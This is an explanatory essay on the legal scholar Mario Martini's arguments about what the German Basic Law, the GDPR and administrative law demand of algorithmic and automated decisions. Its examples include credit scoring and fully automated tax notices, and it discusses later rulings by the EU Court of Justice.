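# Mario Martini on what the German Basic Law demands of algorithms

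## Who is Mario Martini, and which rules of the Basic Law does he apply to algorithms?

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law, the branch of law that governs the state and its dealings with citizens. He writes about what software may decide about people, basing much of his answer on the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), Germany's constitution of 1949. The Basic Law has no article on algorithms, and its fundamental rights primarily bind the state, while private companies run much of the software that scores, ranks and filters people. Martini tries to derive specific duties for whoever builds or uses such software from those general rights.

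### Career and main texts

Martini wrote his doctorate on environmental law and qualified as a professor in 2006 with a study of the market as a tool of state allocation. After a professorship in Munich, he held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. From 2016 he also headed the "Digitalisation" programme at the German Research Institute for Public Administration, according to Duncker & Humblot's author page *Mario Martini*. In July 2018 he joined the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government on data and algorithms, according to CAIS's *Mario Martini*. In 2024 he left Speyer for the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, run by the German armed forces, where he is now professor of public law and digitalisation. The university's *Prof. Mario Martini* dates the move to July, while its *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini* dates it to October.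 He has kept his research area at the German Research Institute for Public Administration.

Martini developed his argument about algorithms in a project funded by the federal justice ministry, "Control of Algorithms in the Internet of Things". Martini (2017) published the interim findings as *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* in the Juristenzeitung, a leading German law journal. In the long version, *Blackbox Algorithmus*, Martini (2019) explains why regulation is needed, looks for models in the law on older risky technologies, and arranges possible rules by when they would apply, from before a program's first use to after the damage. Michael Kolain and Jan Mysegades collaborated on the book.

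The third text is a legal opinion for the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), dated May 2019. In *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, Martini (2019) states that the opinion builds on the article and the book and incorporates both directly into its text. A reader can follow the main argument from the article and the opinion, and go to the book for the literature. Both sponsors, the ministry and the federation, dealt with consumer protection, and the proposals lean towards the consumer, but they also repeatedly address the costs for small firms.

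An English version, *Regulating Algorithms* (2020), appeared as a chapter in the volume *Algorithms and Law*. In a review of the volume, *Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law*, de Elizalde (2022) called it an important milestone in a debate whose participants increasingly consider existing law fit for artificial intelligence, with changes. Martini shares this view. De Elizalde summarizes his chapter but does not evaluate it.

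Since 2021 Martini has worked mostly with co-authors. The publication list of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich includes a 2022 paper with Christian Drews on manipulative cookie banners, another from that year with Carolin Kemper on the security of brain-computer interfaces, and a 2024 study with Jonas Botta on how Germany should organise its supervision of AI. The largest item is *KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Martini, 2024), a 1,178-page commentary on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. A second edition followed in 2025. The article and the opinion both predate the AI Act, so they describe a large gap in the law that legislators have since partly filled.

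### What Martini means by the black box

Martini defines an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to finish a task in finite time. His broader term, algorithm-based decision process, covers both decisions that software makes and decisions that it only prepares for a human. If a bank's program refuses a loan and nobody looks at the case, the decision is fully automated, because no human contributes anything of their own to it. If the program only produces a credit score, which a clerk weighs before deciding, the process is still algorithm-based, but a human has made the decision.

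The phrase "black box" comes from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Martini credits. In the opinion, Martini traces the opacity to a legal cause and a technical one.

The legal cause is secrecy. A company's program code is usually a trade secret, so someone the program rejects has no right to read it. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, is of limited help because few people understand the code and operators add their own configurations to it.

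Learning systems are hard to explain because their decision rules come from training data and can change in use, instead of being written line by line. The developer feeds the system examples, the system adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit them, and it then applies the resulting pattern to new cases. In a neural network, the result depends on countless small weighted steps at the individual nodes. Martini writes that even the makers can often say only afterwards that the system reached a decision, and not why. Reading the program code helps little, because the code does not contain the pattern that the training produced.

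A statute can lift secrecy, for instance by letting a court inspect the code behind closed doors, but it cannot make a neural network understandable by ordering its publication. This is one reason why Martini rejects a general duty to disclose source code. He does not accept technical difficulty as a complete excuse, though, because the law may still be able to demand things that are hard to build. Software also changes through updates and learning, so a judgment that becomes final two years after the harm may concern a program that no longer exists in that form.

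### Three risks

Martini starts the article from three risks: opacity, discrimination, and the concentration of market and opinion power.

Opacity harms people even when the decision is correct. They lose track of who collects their data and what conclusions others draw from it, and they may come to feel watched or steered. They also lose the means to defend themselves, because they can check whether a decision was lawful only if they know and understand the data, the sequence of steps and the weight of each criterion.

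Discrimination arises because profiling software assesses individuals using statistics about groups. The correlations it finds need not be causal. Martini gives the example that teenagers eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, which does not show that chocolate causes acne. A resident of Neukölln, a poorer district of Berlin, may get worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg. If such outcomes feed into later decisions, the software can entrench the inequality it started from. The designers' attitudes and their employers' commercial aims also influence the model, so its appearance of mathematical objectivity is misleading.

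Some of Martini's evidence is weaker than the point it supports. He warns that online shops can quote owners of Apple computers a higher price for the same product, but the newspaper report he cites concerned a travel site that steered Mac users towards more expensive hotels. His main example is Compas, a program that courts in Wisconsin and elsewhere in the United States use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. He writes that the gap between predicted and actual reoffending is twice as large for Black people as for white people. The investigation behind this claim, by the news organisation ProPublica, used Florida records and found instead that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker answered that a given score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate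 in both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ. Whether the program treats the groups unequally therefore depends on the measure of error, and a lawyer applying a ban on discrimination has to choose one.

Concentration of power follows from the economics of platforms. A platform with more users collects more data, which improves its predictions and attracts more users. Martini argues that, in the worst case, data companies can keep competitors out of the market, steer public opinion and monitor behaviour closely. This risk plays the smallest part in his constitutional argument. In the opinion, he separates competition law, which concerns the market, from the regulation of algorithms, which is meant above all to protect consumers and their personality rights.

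He also concedes at the end of the article that, as of 2017, fears of misuse were more common than actual violations of the law. This matters for a constitutional argument because a legislator who restricts companies based on a forecast has more to justify than one who responds to proven harm.

### The constitutional rules

Articles 1 to 19 of the Basic Law contain most of the fundamental rights, and Article 20 sets out the basic structure of the state. The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe has given these short articles most of their detailed meaning. Martini largely accepts the court's definitions, and his contribution is to apply them to software.

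**Human dignity (Article 1(1)).** Dignity is inviolable, and all state authority must respect and protect it. The usual test is the object formula, which the legal scholar Günter Dürig put forward in the 1950s. It holds that the state violates human dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. In 1969 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea to data in a case about a household survey. It held that the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue a person's whole personality, but it upheld the survey. In 2006 it used the formula to strike down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. A violation of dignity is always unconstitutional because dignity cannot be balanced against other interests, so the threshold for finding one has to be high. The court remarked in 1970 that the formula only points in a direction,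 since people are often the object of circumstances and of the law. Refusing someone an instalment plan is far less serious than shooting down an airliner, so anyone who applies the formula to software has to explain how it extends to such cases.

The right to **informational self-determination** (Article 2(1) with Article 1(1)) lets people decide, in principle, how their personal data are disclosed and used. The Basic Law does not mention this right. The Federal Constitutional Court derived it from the free development of the personality together with human dignity in its census judgment of December 1983, after many citizens had objected to a planned national census. *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung* opens with the core of the court's reasoning: integrated information systems can combine separate data collections into a more or less complete picture of a person, who cannot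 adequately check its accuracy or control its use. The court feared that people who do not know what others know about them will adapt their behaviour and may give up exercising their rights. It concluded that under automatic data processing no item of data is trivial in itself, because its significance depends on what it can be combined with. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, on the basis of a clear and proportionate statute. The court accepted most of the census but struck down, among other things, the plan to use the answers to correct local population registers.

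Martini's worry about profiling is close to this reasoning, with one large difference: in 1983 the state was collecting the data.

**Equality (Article 3).** All people are equal before the law, and paragraph 3 forbids disadvantage on listed grounds, including sex, origin, race, faith and disability. Since a 1980 decision, the Federal Constitutional Court has asked whether the differences between two groups are of a kind and weight that can justify treating the groups differently. Software sorts people into groups by design, so this question arises constantly. Martini observes that bans on discrimination are foreign to the binary nature of a program. Deleting the forbidden attribute from the data does not prevent discrimination, because an address or a first name can serve as a proxy for it.

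Fundamental rights are first of all defences against the state. The **duty to protect** also requires the state to shield people's fundamental rights from harm by other private parties. The Federal Constitutional Court developed this duty in its first abortion judgment of 1975, from the right to life and the word "protect" in Article 1(1). Martini's whole argument about private companies depends on it. In the opinion, he calls the regulation of algorithms at its core an expression of the state's duties to protect the rights closest to human dignity, especially informational self-determination and equality. The companies have fundamental rights too, such as occupational freedom and property, and the legislator has to reconcile the two sides.

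**Democracy and the rule of law (Article 20).** All state authority comes from the people, and the administration and the courts must obey statute and law. In a 1990 judgment on local voting rights for foreigners, the Federal Constitutional Court required an unbroken chain of legitimation linking every exercise of state power to the people. Voters elect a parliament, parliament elects a head of government and passes statutes, ministers answer to parliament, and officials apply the statutes under ministers' instructions. A program that issues tax assessments must also fit into that chain.

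**Access to the courts (Article 19(4)).** If public authority violates a person's rights, that person may go to court. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court read this as a right to judicial review that is effective in practice. Opaque algorithms directly threaten this right, because a judge cannot review reasons that nobody can state. The article covers only public authority, but a similar guarantee for disputes between private parties follows from the rule of law.

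Under the **essential-matters doctrine**, parliament itself must decide what is essential to the exercise of fundamental rights, and may not leave it to ministries or private bodies. In the leading case, the 1978 Kalkar decision on a fast breeder reactor, the court held that parliament had to take the basic decision for or against this use of nuclear energy. But the statute could tie safety requirements to the state of science and technology, since a fixed text would soon be out of date. Parliament is in much the same position when it regulates learning software.

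Martini usually cites these articles together with their counterparts in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This makes sense because data protection is largely EU law, and since November 2019 the Constitutional Court has reviewed the application of fully harmonised EU law against the Charter instead of the Basic Law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is as important to Martini as any article of the constitution. The regulation has applied since May 2018, and Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented.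 In the cases of contract and consent, the person may at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

Martini sees behind this rule the idea that software should not be able to reduce people to mere objects of its decisions. He also finds the rule much too narrow, because it has many exceptions and does not apply when a human makes the final decision on the basis of a program's recommendation. He concluded that credit scoring as such falls outside Article 22, because a score only prepares a decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled otherwise in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

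## Must the state protect people from algorithms that companies use?

Martini answers yes, but his argument takes several steps because the Basic Law places no direct obligations on companies such as credit agencies or online shops.

### From the constitution to private companies

Fundamental rights primarily bind the state, so a person rejected by a company's program cannot simply sue the company for breaching the constitution. Protection comes either from a statute or from a court that reads the constitution's values into existing private law. Martini stresses that the company can invoke its own fundamental rights against excessive state regulation.

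Martini doubts that people can protect themselves by reading the terms and refusing consent. Most people cannot tell how the software works, and even those who say they value their privacy rarely act on it, a gap known as the privacy paradox. He cites an experiment that tested whether some 3,000 students would trade privacy for pizza. He does not attribute such behaviour to stupidity, because reading pages of terms takes time, the service is useful now, and the harm is distant and uncertain, so people usually choose convenience. The same calculation deters them from suing over small violations, because a lawsuit costs the claimant more than it brings in, even if everyone else would benefit from the judgment.

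From this he concludes that the law should treat data protection more strongly, though not exclusively, as the protection of a collective good. What one person does with their data affects others, and the law may take this into account. The idea fits profiling particularly well, because when software judges people by group statistics, everyone who hands over their data helps refine the judgments about those who did not. Martini wants the state to check consent terms for fairness instead of leaving this to each user. He considers Article 7(4) of the GDPR a first step that does not go far enough. Under that article, consent is suspect if a company makes a contract depend on data it does not need for the contract.

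Such protection can seem paternalistic, because a state that second-guesses consent restricts the self-determination it wants to protect. But the Constitutional Court had already accepted part of the argument for protection. In 2006 it ruled for a woman who had claimed disability benefits and refused to sign her insurer's blanket release from confidentiality. The court held that where one side can in effect dictate the contract, the state must make sure that the other side's informational self-determination does not exist only on paper. That reasoning covers unequal bargaining power, but it does not obviously cover a user who can choose among ten comparable apps and picks the one that collects the most data.

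The state owes its duty to protect to people whose rights are in danger. A collective good can give parliament a good reason to legislate, but it does not by itself entitle anyone to demand legislation. Martini therefore has to base the duty on individual rights, above all informational self-determination and equality. He argues that the duty is strongest where software also has lasting effects on other rights, such as health, freedom of opinion or the choice of an occupation.

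### How deep does the software reach?

A duty this broad needs a threshold, or it would cover even harmless tools such as pocket calculators. Martini first considers thresholds that are easy to measure and finds them inadequate. The GDPR exempts many firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a record of their processing, but the size of a firm's workforce reveals little about its effect on other people. Turnover is no better, since Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook data for political campaigns, threatened the privacy of a great many people without billions in turnover. The number of people affected is more useful but still unreliable. Millions use a calculator app without any danger to their rights, while 80 robots that transport chemicals may be far more dangerous.

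Martini settles on fundamental-rights sensitivity as the measure. The more deeply an application affects protected rights, the greater the need for transparency and equal treatment, and the easier it becomes to justify restricting the company's property rights and occupational freedom.

To determine the depth, he first asks whether the software affects public life, everyday social life or the private sphere. He warns against applying this division mechanically, since the areas overlap and some conduct, such as joining a demonstration, is sensitive precisely because it is public. He then considers effects on rights beyond data protection, and whether the software uses specially protected data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. Finally, he asks whether the software can exclude people from important areas of life and whether they have alternatives.

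He takes these last two criteria from a case about a football stadium ban. In 2006 the club MSV Duisburg banned a young Bayern Munich supporter from stadiums nationwide after clashes between fans, because the police were investigating him. The prosecutors later dropped the case as minor, but the ban stayed in place. The Constitutional Court rejected the supporter's complaint in April 2018, but it also limited organisers' freedom to exclude people. If a private organiser opens an event to the general public, and exclusion from it considerably affects a person's participation in social life, the organiser may not exclude people arbitrarily. It needs an objective reason, such as a well-founded fear of future trouble. In such cases, the court said, it can matter how important a service is to society, how powerful one side is, and whether people can avoid the situation.

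Martini applies this to software that acts as a gatekeeper. Stricter rules are justified if an application controls access to a central area of life. If consumers have plenty of equivalent alternatives, there is less need for regulation, and their own responsibility for choosing well matters more.

The transfer is plausible, but he overstates the decision when he describes companies in this position as exceptionally subject to a direct obligation under fundamental rights. The court spoke of an indirect effect, which reaches private parties through the interpretation of private law. He also doesn't use the part of the decision that would have helped him most, the requirement that the organiser give reasons on request and, as a rule, hear the person beforehand. The court drew from the equality clause a duty of one private party to give reasons to another, which is much closer to what he wants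 from software operators than a general appeal to the duty to protect.

Even above the threshold, the legislature has to take the company's rights into account. It must reconcile the competing freedoms so that each keeps as much effect as possible, and every obligation must be proportionate. Martini suggests a kind of reverse impact assessment, in which the authority considers what compliance would cost, whether a start-up could manage it, and whether trade secrets might leak. He concedes that "exclusion from central areas of life" and "social power" are too vague to serve as the only legal test, since neither the operator nor the person affected could predict the result. Someone therefore has to translate them into concrete categories, and who may do so is a separate constitutional question.

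### A credit score that costs someone a flat

Martini gives the example of credit scores. Anyone whom Schufa rates as a poor risk will find it hard or impossible to open a bank account, get a mobile phone contract or rent a flat. The rating may be wrong because the data are wrong, the model rests on false assumptions, or the software has confused the person with a namesake.

Suppose a landlord refuses to rent a flat to a woman because of her score. The refusal affects where she can live, and she cannot escape by finding another landlord if the next one asks the same agency. Exclusion and the lack of alternatives put the case over the threshold for state protection, even though the area of life alone would make it seem fairly harmless, since bills and loans belong to everyday social life and not to the intimate sphere. Martini therefore wants the largest agencies to have a legal duty to ensure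 that the criteria in their scoring formulas are compatible with society's values. A small online shop that scores customers only to decide whether they may pay by invoice would face lighter requirements, because customers can pay in advance or shop elsewhere.

Under Martini's rules, she would learn before the decision that software was assessing her. He wants easily recognisable symbols for this, because another paragraph in the privacy notice would go unread. The opinion adds the idea of a traffic-light label showing how sensitive the application is.

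After the refusal, she would receive a short, intelligible account of the comparison groups, parameters and principles behind her result, together with the personal data that went into it. Martini compares this to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. A landlord who dislikes an applicant does not generally have to explain a refusal, and Martini does not want to require reasons from all private parties. He justifies the special duty on operators of software on the grounds that it finds correlations rather than causes and makes mistakes that a human would not make. Where such errors threaten sensitive interests, he thinks the operator should give reasons, unless doing so would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

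One can object that human landlords also reason from stereotypes, and that their reasons are no easier to inspect. Scale may be the better reason to treat software differently. A flawed score affects the woman's applications to every building in the city, whereas a prejudiced landlord affects only the applicants for one building. Martini's gatekeeper criterion fits this argument.

However, she would not have a right to a *correct* score. Martini rejects the right to contest unreliable inferences that the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed, because nobody has a right to be seen by others in a particular way, and because a private individual would achieve little by arguing with a company about its assessments. He would rather have a supervisory authority examine the model itself. The scoring agency would have to prove a statistically valid connection between each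 criterion and the outcome it predicts, and state how uncertain the prediction is. These requirements would become stricter as the potential damage increases.

A statistically valid criterion can still discriminate. Her address may help to predict defaults, but using it may still be unfair to someone who always pays. Martini therefore also requires that each criterion be legally permissible, which leaves the legislature to decide which accurate predictors to forbid.

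The authority could monitor the agency with control algorithms, programs that search its results for conspicuous patterns and test which factors weigh most heavily. It would also get a technical interface to the system the agency actually uses. Outsiders have struggled without one. OpenSchufa, a campaign that collected credit records from volunteers, was soon limited by having too little data from too narrow a range of people. Consumer associations would still not get direct access, but they could compel the authority to run a test if they had evidence of unlawful practices.

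Of all the instruments, Martini is most hesitant about official approval before first use. He thinks it is generally excessive for companies and reserves it mainly for cases such as care robots, which can injure people, or software with considerable influence on elections. He lists credit scoring among the sectors that may deserve stricter rules, but he does not say that a credit agency should need a licence for its formula.

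If she goes to court, her difficulty is that all the evidence is on the agency's servers. Martini borrows a solution from medical and product liability. She would only have to present facts that make it more likely than not that an impermissible factor, such as her sex, went into the result. The agency would then have to rebut this with its logs or by proving that it had supervised the system properly. In the article, Martini expects the courts to develop this rule, but in the opinion he asks the legislature for it.

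Martini argues that none of this requires the agency to publish its source code. Publishing it would be of little use for learning systems and would reveal a trade secret to competitors. He considers publication disproportionate because the authority or the court can inspect the code in confidence, which is a milder means.

### Does the constitution require any of this?

The Constitutional Court gives parliament wide discretion. It finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has done nothing, if its measures are plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate, or if they fall far short of the aim. In its climate decision of March 2021, the court applied this test and found no breach of the duty. In December 2021 it found one, because parliament had taken no precautions to protect disabled people if intensive care beds ran out in the pandemic. The court ordered parliament to act without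 delay, but even then let it choose how.

By that standard, it is hard to derive a requirement for a traffic-light label or a control algorithm from the Basic Law. When Martini wrote the opinion, the GDPR was in force, and Germany's equal treatment act already covered employment and many everyday contracts. The protection does have the gap he identifies, which concerns software that prepares a human decision without formally making it, but that gap does not by itself make the protection wholly inadequate.

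Martini calls his proposals a toolkit from which the legislature should take what suits the case, and he considers how the pieces fit together essentially a matter of political agreement. So he argues that the state must protect people, but not that it must use any particular instrument. The duty to protect is more useful for justifying a law than for requiring a specific one. When a credit agency complains that a reporting duty restricts its occupational freedom, the legislature can answer that it is protecting rights of the same rank.

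Martini recognizes that the GDPR largely prevents member states from adding data protection duties of their own, so the German parliament could not enact many of his proposals. He addresses them to the EU. But a duty under the Basic Law binds the German state, and it cannot oblige Germany to pass a law that only the EU may pass. For most of his proposals, the argument therefore has to rest on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

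### Is informational self-determination the right foundation?

Some scholars think that the right on which Martini relies is misconceived. Behrendt (2023), in *Entzauberung des Rechts auf informationelle Selbstbestimmung*, goes furthest, arguing that it is not a fundamental right and that the Constitutional Court could not have made it one. The book argues that people live among others who notice them, remember them and form opinions about them, and that they usually need others to do so to achieve anything. A right that treats all handling of information about a person as needing justification therefore cannot distinguish between help and harm. Behrendt builds on earlier critics, among them Marion Albers, Karl-Heinz Ladeur and Hans Peter Bull, and admits that they have not persuaded the court. Behrendt still holds that information about people is protected, but derives that protection from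 the other fundamental rights.

The court has moved somewhat away from the idea that people control their data. In November 2019, six months after Martini's opinion, it said that between private parties the right gives people a chance to influence the context in which others use their data and to have a say in what others attribute to them.

The criticism only partly weakens Martini's argument. He too denies that anyone can dictate how others see them. In the case of the flat, the injury is that the woman cannot rent a home, which one can describe in terms of equality and participation without any right over data. His argument is weaker where no one suffers such an injury, for example when a social network sorts its users into personality types and only shows them different advertisements. The duty to protect then has to rest almost entirely on informational self-determination.

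### What the Court of Justice has done to the argument

In 2017 Martini argued that Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for scoring, breached EU law because it lacked the basis it needed in the GDPR. In his view, a credit score only prepares a decision and so falls outside Article 22, which meant that the power to authorise automated decisions could not provide that basis. Nor could the clause on tasks in the public interest, because credit agencies pursue private business. In the opinion, he nevertheless recommends Section 31's requirement of a valid statistical method as a starting point for EU rules on profiling in general.

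The Schufa judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) removed the premise by treating a credit score as a decision when the lender relies heavily on it. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how Schufa had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. If such a score were not a decision, the Court of Justice reasoned, nobody would owe her an explanation, because the bank does not know how the score was calculated and the agency, which does, would not have decided anything. Martini had described nearly the same gap and thought only new legislation could close it, but the court closed part of it by interpreting existing law.

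Martini's conclusion about section 31 has held up better than his reasoning. If scoring can be a decision, member states may in principle authorise it by statute, so one of his two objections no longer applies. But the referring court in Wiesbaden also had serious doubts about section 31. The Court of Justice left that court to examine them, and added that a national rule must also respect the GDPR's general conditions for lawful processing.

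The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerns a case much like Martini's examples. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because she would not understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case.

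Martini had written in the opinion that the GDPR contains no general duty to explain an individual decision. That reading of the law no longer holds, but the court now requires roughly what he wanted as policy, which was an intelligible explanation instead of source code, with secrets examined behind closed doors. It requires less than he wanted in one respect, since the right to an explanation still depends on an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22. If the landlord looks at the score but gives real weight to the applicant's income and references, the applicant may still have no such right.

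German legislation has not kept pace. In February 2024 the federal government proposed replacing section 31 with a new section 37a, which would have barred scoring with address data, names or information from social networks. This would have helped the resident of Neukölln. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early, leaving scoring governed mainly by the GDPR as the Court of Justice interprets it. Since 20 November 2026, member states have also had to apply the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which lets credit applicants demand an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The directive does not help the woman looking for a flat, because a tenancy is not a credit agreement.

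## When may the state let a machine decide?

When a public authority uses software to decide, Martini does not need to invoke the state's duty to protect, because fundamental rights bind the state directly. The authority also needs a basis in law. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz), the general rule since 1 January 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. German authorities usually settle individual cases through administrative acts, such as building permits or fee notices.

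### Tax bills and demolition orders

For decades German lawyers disagreed about whether a machine could issue such an act. Karl Zeidler argued in 1959 that an act of state requires a human act of will. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that officials supply the will when they decide to hand the procedure to the machine. In *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, Ludwigs and Velling (2023) explain that section 35a ended this dispute by recognising fully automated acts. They distinguish full automation from the older practice, in which a clerk established the facts and a machine applied the rule to them. In a fully automated procedure, the software also collects and checks the facts.

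Tax assessments are the most important example, although they fall under a parallel rule in the Fiscal Code. An employee files her tax return electronically, and the tax office already has her wage data from her employer. A risk management program looks for implausible figures. If it finds none, the software calculates the tax and issues the notice without any official seeing the case. The return also has a field for anything she thinks an official should look at, and filling it in takes the case out of the automated procedure. Once the facts are settled, the law normally allows only one correct amount of tax.

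A building authority that discovers a garage without a permit *may* order the owner to demolish it, but does not have to. It must consider whether the owner could still get a permit, whether a milder order would be enough, and how it has treated similar garages nearby. This discretion means that more than one decision may be lawful, so section 35a rules out full automation. The Bundestag's finance committee, which proposed the section, reasoned that discretion requires a human act of will. The section also rules out full automation where an authority has a margin of assessment, which means that the law leaves it the final decision on how an open term applies, as in the grading of many examinations.

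The permission must come from a statute, an ordinance or a by-law. An authority cannot grant it to itself by internal instruction, and where the decisions are essential to fundamental rights, parliament has to pass a statute. Such a legal basis also meets the condition in Article 22 of the GDPR that national law must authorise these decisions. Leaving the choice to lawmakers also has a practical reason, because once a procedure runs automatically, a change in the law takes effect only after someone has rewritten the program. Lawmakers have permitted automated decisions for online vehicle registration and, since June 2020, for notices about the broadcasting fee.

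In German law a red traffic light is an administrative act, though no official decides on it. Nobody concludes that this makes traffic lights unlawful, so lawyers either read an unwritten exception into section 35a or find permission for them in the road traffic rules. The example shows that a decision is not objectionable merely because no human makes it.

### Where Martini and Nink draw the line

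Martini examined the limits of automation with the legal scholar David Nink in two articles, *Wenn Maschinen entscheiden* (2017) and *Subsumtionsautomaten ante portas?* (2018). One hard case is what German lawyers call intended discretion, where the law prescribes a normal outcome and lets the authority depart from it only in unusual circumstances. Martini and Nink argue against fully automating it, although it looks easy to program, because someone has to check each time whether the case is unusual. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing. A programmer can list the known exceptions, but a new case may be unusual in a way that nobody listed.

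Martini and Nink also rule out automating the objection procedure, in which the authority re-examines whether its own decision was lawful and sensible before the case goes to court. If section 35a bars software from exercising discretion, they argue, it must also bar software from judging whether someone else exercised it sensibly.

Ludwigs and Velling are more permissive where discretion has shrunk to zero, meaning that only one decision would be lawful. They would allow automation if discretion has shrunk for a general reason, such as an administrative guideline that fixes the result for a whole class of cases. If the reason lies in one person's circumstances, they doubt that software can recognise it. They were judging the software of the time. Language models can read a free-text account of someone's circumstances, so the objection now has to rest more on who is responsible for the reading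 than on whether a machine can do it.

A law may use a vague term, such as requiring a trader to be "reliable", without giving the authority any discretion, and the courts then review the result in full. The wording of section 35a allows automation in such cases, however hard the term is to apply. Some scholars want to extend the exclusion to them, but Ludwigs and Velling reject this as incompatible with the text. In practice, complicated cases usually end up with an official anyway, because the Act also requires authorities to take into account facts that matter in the individual case and that the automatic procedure would miss. Tax and social security law have a more flexible test, which permits automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Ludwigs and Velling see such a reason where the legal terms are demanding, and cite Martini's 2021 handbook chapter on digital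 administration in support.

Being in section 35a does not make any of these limits a constitutional requirement, so a later or more specialised statute can depart from them as far as the constitution allows. Schleswig-Holstein kept a corresponding limit in its 2022 act on the use of information technology. Bavaria's digital act of the same year does not exclude discretionary decisions from full automation, but it requires authorities to check their automatic systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and economy, and to accompany the use of AI with control measures and legal protection. Bavaria thus replaces a restriction on the type of decision with requirements for the system, which is close to Martini's general approach to regulating software.

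### Stricter rules for public software

Martini argues that a check of public authorities' software before first use should in principle be mandatory, whereas for companies he regards prior official approval as an exception. Inspectors would examine the program code and the connection to the databases. For a learning system, they would also check whether its training met standard requirements.

A check before first use soon becomes outdated if the system continues to learn. Martini and Nink therefore proposed routinely validating learning systems for as long as they are used in administrative procedures. In the 2017 article, Martini extends supervision to the training environment, the validity of the test data and the accuracy of the underlying records. He also wants authorities to run risk management systems that check for unexpected errors. If a decision relies on ethnic origin or sexual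 orientation, or if the risk of indirect discrimination is high, the system could pass the case to a human.

The authority would also have to log how the software was modelled, which parameters it used and what it learned. Without these logs, nobody could later prove or disprove an error. Martini admits that fully logging a learning or highly networked system can be extremely expensive, so he would adjust the duty to how sensitive the decision is and allow exceptions for hardship.

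Risk management has a different purpose in existing tax law. The Fiscal Code uses it mainly to select returns for closer review, and officials must also check a random sample. The Code forbids the tax authorities to publish details that could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax. This is understandable, since a taxpayer who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. But as a result, the most advanced automated procedure in German administration relies partly on secret criteria that Martini would want open to scrutiny. Confidential inspection by an authority or court, which he proposes for trade secrets, would work here too.

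### Reasons that a court can review

Martini derives the duty to give reasons from section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under its first paragraph, an authority must state the main facts and legal grounds for a written decision. An authority with discretion should also show what considerations guided it. Martini wants programmers to build an explanation of each individual decision into the software where possible. He also wants the explanation to be more detailed when the danger of discrimination and the effect on the person are greater.

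The model Martini relies on does not fully cover automated decisions. The second paragraph of section 39 exempts acts issued with the help of automatic devices from the duty to give reasons if the circumstances do not call for them. Similar exceptions apply to the prior hearing and the signature. The exceptions date from 1976, when computers had too little memory to produce individual texts easily. Ludwigs and Velling consider that argument obsolete but do not conclude that the exceptions are unlawful. An automatic notice needs no signature, and the exemption from giving reasons now adds little because another exception usually applies, for instance when the authority has granted the application. The 1976 rule leaves the recipient of an unfavourable decision in a weaker position than Martini would accept, although since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment she may have a separate right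 to an explanation under the GDPR.

The missing explanation damages judicial review more for some decisions than for others. If a taxpayer challenges her assessment, the court can apply the tax law to the facts and reach its own figure without knowing how the program worked. With the demolition order, the court may not replace the authority's choice with its own. It examines whether the authority recognised its discretion, considered the right factors and stayed within the limits of the law. It cannot do so if nobody can state the considerations behind the order. This justifies the line in section 35a better than the committee's appeal to human will does, and it follows directly from the guarantee of effective judicial protection in Article 19(4).

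The courts have treated breaches of section 35a leniently. In December 2021 the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia considered a broadcasting fee notice that may have lacked the required legal permission. It had no serious doubt that the later decision on the objection had cured any such defect. On this view, an unauthorised automatic act is usually unlawful but not void, and the authority can repair it. According to Ludwigs and Velling, it cannot do so where the law required discretion and nobody exercised it.

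Full automation makes the objection procedure more important, because it may be the first time a person looks at the case. Several German states have largely abolished it. The administrative lawyer Ulrich Stelkens has argued for strengthening it for fully automated acts, which fits Martini and Nink's view that software should not take over this stage.

### Does human dignity require a human decision?

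Martini reads Article 22 of the GDPR as protecting people from becoming mere objects of software, a reading close to the object formula for human dignity. He illustrates the danger with "Computer says no", the catchphrase of a clerk in the British comedy series *Little Britain*, who types in a customer's request and reads out the refusal.

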